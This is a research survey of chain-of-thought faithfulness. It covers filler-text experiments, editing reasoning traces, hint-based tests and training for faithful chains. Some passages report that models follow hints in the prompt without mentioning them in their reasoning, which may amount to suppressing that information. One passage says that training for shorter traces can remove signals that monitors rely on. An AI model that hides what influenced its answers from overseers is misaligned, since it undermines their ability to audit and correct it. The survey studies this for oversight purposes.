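Text written before an answer can help even when it contains no facts. Gekhman and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the text matters, not just the use of reasoning mode. They attribute this to the extra computation that each additional piece of text gives the model before it answers.

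For example, without reasoning the model wrongly answered that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With reasoning it gave the correct year, 2018, although it mostly restated the question and planned a search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 when filler of the same length replaced the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy over repeated attempts improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then declined, and never matched the accuracy with real reasoning.

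The extracted facts themselves improve accuracy. With reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better when the researchers put these facts in the prompt than when they added filler of similar length. For example, without reasoning, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal, and with filler it named the seventh. When given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. The experiment did not compare true facts with false ones, so it is more direct evidence for supplying relevant facts than for correcting false ones.

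When correction is tested on a reasoning model, some of the gain may come from extra text if the corrected chain is longer than the original or if the answering model reads a list of facts that the baseline lacks. A fair test would include a control with uncorrected or meaningless text of the same length. The GPT-3 results are probably less affected, since early studies of chain-of-thought prompting found no benefit from filler text.

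### When a correction leaves the answer unchanged

Yu and colleagues' objection that nobody inserted these false facts deliberately still applies to comparisons between traces for the same question. Such comparisons control for question difficulty but not for differences between attempts. In one attempt, the model might confuse an author with a namesake and get both the biographical details and the final answer wrong. Correcting the details wouldn't necessarily clear up the confusion.

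To learn whether a step affects the answer, one has to change the step and see whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues point to experiments of this kind in which a model accepted a correction and still reached a wrong answer. The experiments come from *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1, one of the first openly available reasoning models. The researchers asked the model about the documents that define internet standards. They collected questions for which at least four of its five answers contained an error, then inserted corrections at one of three points in the reasoning trace and let the model continue.

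The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but the error was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. Edits near the start of the trace had more effect than later ones. In one case, the correction led the model to drop a false claim, but other errors remained and the answer was only partly better. In another, the model also corrected a further false claim on its own and answered correctly. Sometimes it rejected the edit and introduced new errors.

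Dividing one percentage by the other gives 31%, but Yu and colleagues warn that this is not the chance of recovery after an accepted correction, because the two figures are different aggregates. Some reversals may also have nothing to do with the correction. The rule for choosing questions allowed one right answer in five, so simply rerunning the model would occasionally have fixed an answer.

The figure is low partly because each edit changed so little. The faulty traces contained about seven false claims on average, and the main ones tended to recur, so correcting a trace at one point usually left several other false claims in place. Fact selection and fact generation try to correct every supporting fact in the chain, so the experiment is better evidence against fixing a single step than against correcting a whole chain.

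UnifiedQA answered 28 more questions correctly when He and colleagues gave it the correct supporting facts instead of the generated ones. This is still the clearest sign that better facts can cause better answers, though relevance may account for some of the gain. SAFE also improved accuracy by intervening in the chain, but its verifier supplied guidance as well as checking facts.

The two results probably differ in large part because UnifiedQA had no earlier reasoning to rely on, whereas DeepSeek-R1 still had the rest of its trace. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that models often repeat an old conclusion when new evidence contradicts it.

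### Right answers from wrong steps

Correcting a faulty step can't raise accuracy when the model's answer is already right, and many right answers come with faulty steps. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens with six models that are now old, in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*. They had each model write its reasoning in a fixed format, matched every step to a triple in Freebase, a large knowledge graph, and tested whether the triples formed a path from the question to the right answer. For a question about Justin Bieber's brother, a valid path leads from Justin to his father, Jeremy, and then to Jeremy's son Jaxon.

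Answers scored higher than reasoning on two sets of multi-hop questions, by an average of 15.76 points on ComplexWebQuestions and 16.44 on GrailQA. ChatGPT scored 49.85 for answers and 37.13 for reasoning on ComplexWebQuestions, and 23.69 and 4.17 on GrailQA. A chain had to end in the right answer to count as valid, so the gap roughly measures how often a right answer came with invalid reasoning. For ChatGPT, that would be about a quarter of its right answers on ComplexWebQuestions and more than four fifths on GrailQA.

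The true gaps are probably smaller. When two people checked 100 of ChatGPT's chains from ComplexWebQuestions, they found that the automatic method missed about 16% of the valid ones and wrongly approved few invalid ones. Roughly correcting for this would raise ChatGPT's reasoning score to about 42 and shrink its gap from 12.7 to about 8 points. The method also counted incorrectly formatted chains against the reasoning score. Nguyen and colleagues didn't run the same human check on GrailQA, where a reasoning score of 4 looks suspiciously low.

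They conclude that the gap widens as models grow, perhaps because larger models can produce the answer without reasoning. Their figures support this trend on GrailQA but hardly on ComplexWebQuestions, where the gap was 11.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 12.7 for ChatGPT. The largest gap there was 28.6 points, for Vicuna, a mid-sized model. Most of the faulty chains had factual errors, which selection and generation can correct. Some chains, however, were factually correct and logically coherent but still ended in a wrong answer.

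*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports an even higher rate of faulty reasoning in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on school mathematics, HotpotQA and science questions. In one example, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then gives the product as 12. That is the right answer, but 80 × 0.2 is 16.

Three language models judged every step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani called a trace flawed if its average was below 0.8. By this measure, between 50% and 69% of the right answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. The average on HotpotQA was 68%. These figures depend heavily on the cut-off, since one wrong step makes a four-step trace flawed (0.75) but not a six-step trace (0.83). In a study of frontier models' solutions to hard physics problems, only about one right answer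 in six had a false step behind it, though the standard and the problems were different.

Advani also tested ways to improve the steps and measured their effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. Giving the models ideal background text before they reasoned improved the reasoning score by 0.51 to 0.93 on HotpotQA and by 0.23 to 0.43 on mathematics, but made almost no difference on the science questions. A real search engine would help less. Asking the models to criticise their own reasoning lowered the score by 0.14 on average and by as much as 0.33, consistent with the poor results of self-checking in the SAFE experiments. Larger models may be better at criticising themselves.

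These effects are on the quality of the steps, not on the number of right answers. Invented claims made up 29.7% of the errors with background text and 25.2% without it, which Advani treats as a drawback of retrieval. But the total number of errors may have fallen. If the text reduced that total by more than about 15%, the models made fewer invented claims with it than without it.

Such results make accuracy a poor measure of how well a method corrects facts, because a method can make a chain much more factual while barely changing the number of right answers. On ComplexWebQuestions, correcting ChatGPT's facts could add right answers only among the half of the questions that it got wrong. Where ChatGPT reached the right answer through faulty steps, a perfect correction would leave the score unchanged, and a bad one could lower it.

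## What correction does to faithfulness

A correction that leaves the answer unchanged may still make the reasoning more accurate. He and colleagues therefore scored the source faithfulness of their chains as well as the answers. They used StrategyQA with its own evidence paragraphs, and the results date from 2022:

| Method | Source faithfulness | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 38.73% | – |
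| Best-supported of nine chains | 50.02% | 11.29 points |
| Fact selection | 54.11% | 4.09 points |
| Fact generation | 54.54% | 0.43 points |

About 70% of the total gain comes from choosing the best-supported chain, a step that doesn't correct anything. Replacing sentences in that chain adds four points, and generating new sentences adds less than half a point more.

### The same model chose and graded the facts

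Part of this gain comes from the way He and colleagues measured it, because the entailment model they used to measure faithfulness had also helped choose the facts. Fact selection keeps the sentences that this model scores highly, and the metric then scores those sentences with the same model. The rules that choose between old and newly generated sentences also use its scores. The metric had done best in an earlier comparison of ways to measure factual consistency, but the full version would have required fine-tuning an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. For simplicity, they used a ready-made one.

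If the entailment model gave every sentence a random score between 0 and 1, an ordinary sentence would score 0.5 on average, but the highest-scoring of nine would average 0.9. Measured faithfulness would rise by 40 points even though the sentences were no more accurate. Entailment models recognise support much better than chance, so some of the 16-point gain is probably real, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

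UnifiedQA's much higher accuracy with generated facts doesn't depend on the entailment model's grades, so it is better evidence that the facts were useful. But He and colleagues didn't give UnifiedQA the uncorrected facts from an ordinary chain, so the result doesn't show that correction improved the facts.

An independent measure needs a grader that played no part in choosing the facts. Ideally, people would judge the statements without knowing which method produced them, and would look for evidence themselves. The small human study of Verify-and-Edit did at least use human graders. A second entailment model would be cheaper, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so people would still have to check a sample of its output. The measure should also count how many of the necessary facts a chain contains, so that a method can't score well just by deleting doubtful statements.

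### How to test what determined an answer

Even a chain that agrees completely with its source may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers test process faithfulness by changing the reasoning or the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. The main tests date from 2023.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the chain itself. In one example, a model works out 5! by writing 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. They cut the chain short, reworded the steps, replaced them with dots, or changed 120 to 100. If the model answers 100 after that last change, it is relying on the written result. They found that this reliance varied greatly from task to task, and that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

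An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the chain, or may have used it and corrected the mistake.

The other approach is to add something to the prompt that biases the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that such additions, including an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended this test to reasoning models. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

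Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged a hint in 53.9% of cases when it was a user's suggestion, but in only 35.5% when it relied on consistency with an earlier answer.

These percentages depend heavily on which model judges the chains. In *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the test on 30 models. It couldn't reproduce the published results for DeepSeek-R1. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1's chains appeared far more faithful than Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported, while the older Claude 3 Opus gave a result close to theirs. The original judging prompt wasn't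 available, and without human labels nobody can say which judge was right.

All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This is partly because a model given a correct hint may also find the right answer by itself. Excluding questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint reduced the median gap to 19 points.

### When a chain leaves out an influence

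Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and that hint tests don't distinguish the two. A short text can't describe everything in a large computation, so a chain may omit the hint and still reflect part of what determined the answer.

They began with three small models. In the hint test, at least 80% of the relevant chains from these models were classed as unfaithful. When they replaced these chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. So the chains affected the answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

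Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain. They compared the probability of the hinted answer under different combinations of prompt and chain. The probabilities below are assumed, to show the calculation:

| Prompt | Chain | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 |
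| Without hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the old chain raises the probability of the hinted answer by 0.20 (the direct effect). Keeping the original prompt but using the chain written with the hint present raises it by 0.35 (the indirect effect). When the hint was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. Results for larger models were more mixed. With Qwen3-32B, the chains made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in the question's metadata.

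Another of their arguments, based on sampling many chains for each question, is weaker. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 chains on nearly 90% of questions. But the other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra samples barely helped with the less obvious hints. The extra chains also don't help someone who reads only one.

The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the test with dots on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusion held.

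A chain can reflect a hint's influence and still mislead its reader. Suppose a user suggests that Aristotle used a laptop, and the model writes that he died in 2000 and answers yes. The false date may have helped produce the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from the chain that the suggestion led to the date. Zaman and Srivastava would call this chain incomplete, and it omits what matters most to someone trying to find out why the model made the mistake.

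### Edited chains as explanations

Editing a chain can remove even the partial explanation it gave. Suppose an editor corrects GPT-3's chain about Lil Jon by replacing "Get Low" with "Yeah", and keeps the answer "no". Every statement is now true and the answer is right. But the sentence about "Yeah" didn't exist when GPT-3 answered, so it can't have influenced the answer. The edited chain may be a good argument for the answer, but it is a justification written afterwards and doesn't describe how GPT-3 arrived at it.

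If a model draws a new answer from the corrected facts, those facts can influence the answer. UnifiedQA got 45 more StrategyQA questions right with generated facts than without them, so the facts must have changed at least that many answers. But this doesn't show that the facts determined any particular answer, because UnifiedQA may have answered many of the questions the same way without them. Models that also see their old reasoning often repeat its conclusion.

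Changing one fact at a time can test whether a particular answer depends on the corrected facts. If those facts are that Aristotle died in 322 BC and that the first laptop dates from 1980, changing his death to 2000 should remove the reason for answering no to whether he used a laptop. If the model still answers no, it is probably relying on what it learned about Aristotle in training. Changing only the laptop date to 2000 should not affect the answer, so that test could wrongly suggest that the model was not using the facts.

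Even if the answer passes this test, the corrected facts explain only the new answer. Suppose the original model answered yes based on chain R1, and UnifiedQA answers no from the corrected facts. The statement that Aristotle died in 2000 is the best available clue to why the model answered yes, and the correction deletes it. If a user's suggestion led to the false date, the user gets a better answer, but an auditor who sees only the corrected chain can't tell that the model was open to such suggestions.

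An auditor therefore needs the prompt, the unedited chain and the first answer. A record of each verdict, its evidence and the replacement sentence would also show whether a mistake came from the original model or from the correction. Without these records, editing can raise source faithfulness while making errors harder to trace.

### Restricting what the answering model sees

The strongest argument for these methods is that they can make a new answer depend more on the facts the system displays. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for this from an experiment comparing an ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question into smaller ones.

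One of their questions was whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. It can be split into smaller questions about what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes and answers these smaller questions in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers each one separately, without seeing the original question. It then receives the original question with all the answers to the smaller questions, and gives a final answer.

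They tested an early Claude model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, including StrategyQA and HotpotQA:

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning | Accuracy lost when a user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

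For the third column, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite everything after it. Both forms of decomposition made the answer depend more on the written reasoning. The figures probably understate this dependence, because some answers may have stayed the same when the model recovered from the mistake while rewriting the later steps.

Only factored decomposition made the model less susceptible to a user's suggestion, probably because the suggestion was not in the model's context while it answered the smaller questions. The suggestion was in its context at the last step, which may explain why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points. Factored decomposition also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about four points.

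Fact generation resembles factored decomposition, since a model answers each verifying question from the source text without seeing the original question. If the answering model then receives only the original question and the resulting facts, the old chain can influence it only through the choice of facts, because the verifying questions come from the chain's steps. Getting the full benefit also requires removing suggestions and other irrelevant text from the final prompt. Even then, the model can still answer from memory, because it has to see the question.

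### Training answers to depend on the chain

Developers can also encourage this dependence during training. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a faithful chain as one through which the prompt's influence passes on its way to the answer. For a prompt P, a chain C and an answer A, they require three properties. The last column applies them to the Aristotle question:

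| Property | Definition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A \| C) is low: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer | The chain gives Aristotle's death date but says nothing about laptops |
| Completeness | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing | A user's guess affects the answer but is missing from the chain |
| Necessity | A depends causally on C | The answer stays the same whatever the chain contains |

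Their methods change how rewards update the model during reinforcement learning, but not how the model writes or is rewarded. One version, CoT Gradient, lets only the chain of thought contribute directly to the update, which is meant to stop the model from learning a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. This restriction applies only during training, so the model can use the whole prompt when it answers later.

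In one experiment, a small model was trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, it learned to follow the hints but seldom mentioned them. All four new methods made it mention them more often. With CoT Gradient, the model also answered more questions correctly when the hint was wrong.

In a harder test, a larger model trained on mathematics without any hints. Jia and colleagues then added wrong hints to new problems. The model followed these hints about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training, and it was equally accurate without hints. But after CoT Gradient, about 90% of the chains that followed a hint at least implicitly reflected it, whereas this share fell over the course of ordinary training.

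Jia and colleagues checked their measures by comparing a model that acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases with one that did so in 54.3%. The first model scored as more faithful on most of the measures, but the second did on one measure of necessity. The check covers only two models and treats acknowledging a hint as the standard for faithfulness, an assumption that Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

### Do the steps follow from one another?

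*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean whether the later steps of a chain follow from the earlier ones. The method splits a chain at several points and has a model write a faulty continuation from each. A model then compares the original continuation with the faulty one, and the faithfulness score is the share of comparisons in which it picks the original. With three split points and two kinds of error at each, there are six comparisons, and picking the original in five gives a score of 0.83. The method multiplies this score by a second one, which measures the model's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer.

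In one example, two chains correctly work out that 1 raised to a very large power is 1, but one of them includes an irrelevant remark about numbers raised to the power of 0. When a model rated both chains directly, each scored 0.95. FACT-E gave 0.998 to the clean chain and 0.559 to the one with the irrelevant remark.

Choosing chains this way raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on competition mathematics to 86.61%, compared with 82.79% for self-consistency. On easier school mathematics, the method scored 91.80%, slightly below the 92.80% for self-consistency, while a faster version of FACT-E scored 93.98%.

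FACT-E could be useful after a correction because it might catch a broken connection, like the one left in the Billy Giles chain when only the first step is corrected. Sun and colleagues didn't test it on edited chains, however. It measures neither source faithfulness nor process faithfulness, since it doesn't compare steps with an outside source or test whether the answer depends on the chain.

### When the provider hides the reasoning

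Many of these tests require the full trace, which companies often don't show. Yu and colleagues distinguish between systems that show a full trace, a summary or no reasoning at all. The table applies their distinction to the tests in this section:

| What to check | Full trace | Summary | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer agree with a source? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do the steps agree with a source? | Yes | Only those in the summary | No |
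| Does a hint in the prompt change the answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the reasoning mention the hint? | Yes | Only if the summary includes it | No |
| Does altering the reasoning change the answer? | Only if users can insert text into the trace | No | No |

A summary can help someone check the answer, but it may omit a false step that affected that answer. When applied to a summary, fact selection and fact generation can check only the claims it includes. The summary may also contain an error that wasn't in the trace.

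This affects most of the leading closed models. In the Redwood Research test, all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models provided only summaries of their reasoning. GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, whereas GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. We can't tell from the summaries whether the hints were also missing from the newer models' reasoning.

Final answers reveal even less than thinking traces. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of thinking traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers that followed did. Young suggests that the models suppress this information. A simpler explanation is that answers usually leave out most of the reasoning behind them. In either case, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

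Even a full trace may become less informative as developers change how they train models. Yu and colleagues report that training models to write shorter traces can remove signs that a monitor relies on, with little loss of accuracy. A developer who tracked only accuracy might not notice that those signs were gone.

If a provider hides a model's reasoning, a user can ask the model to include its steps in the answer and check those, but they are new text and may differ from the hidden reasoning. The corrected facts are easier to study because the system's designer puts them in the prompt. The designer can remove or change one, ask again several times, and see how often the answer changes. This directly tests whether the new answer depends on the corrected facts, and it works with any model, even one that hides its reasoning.
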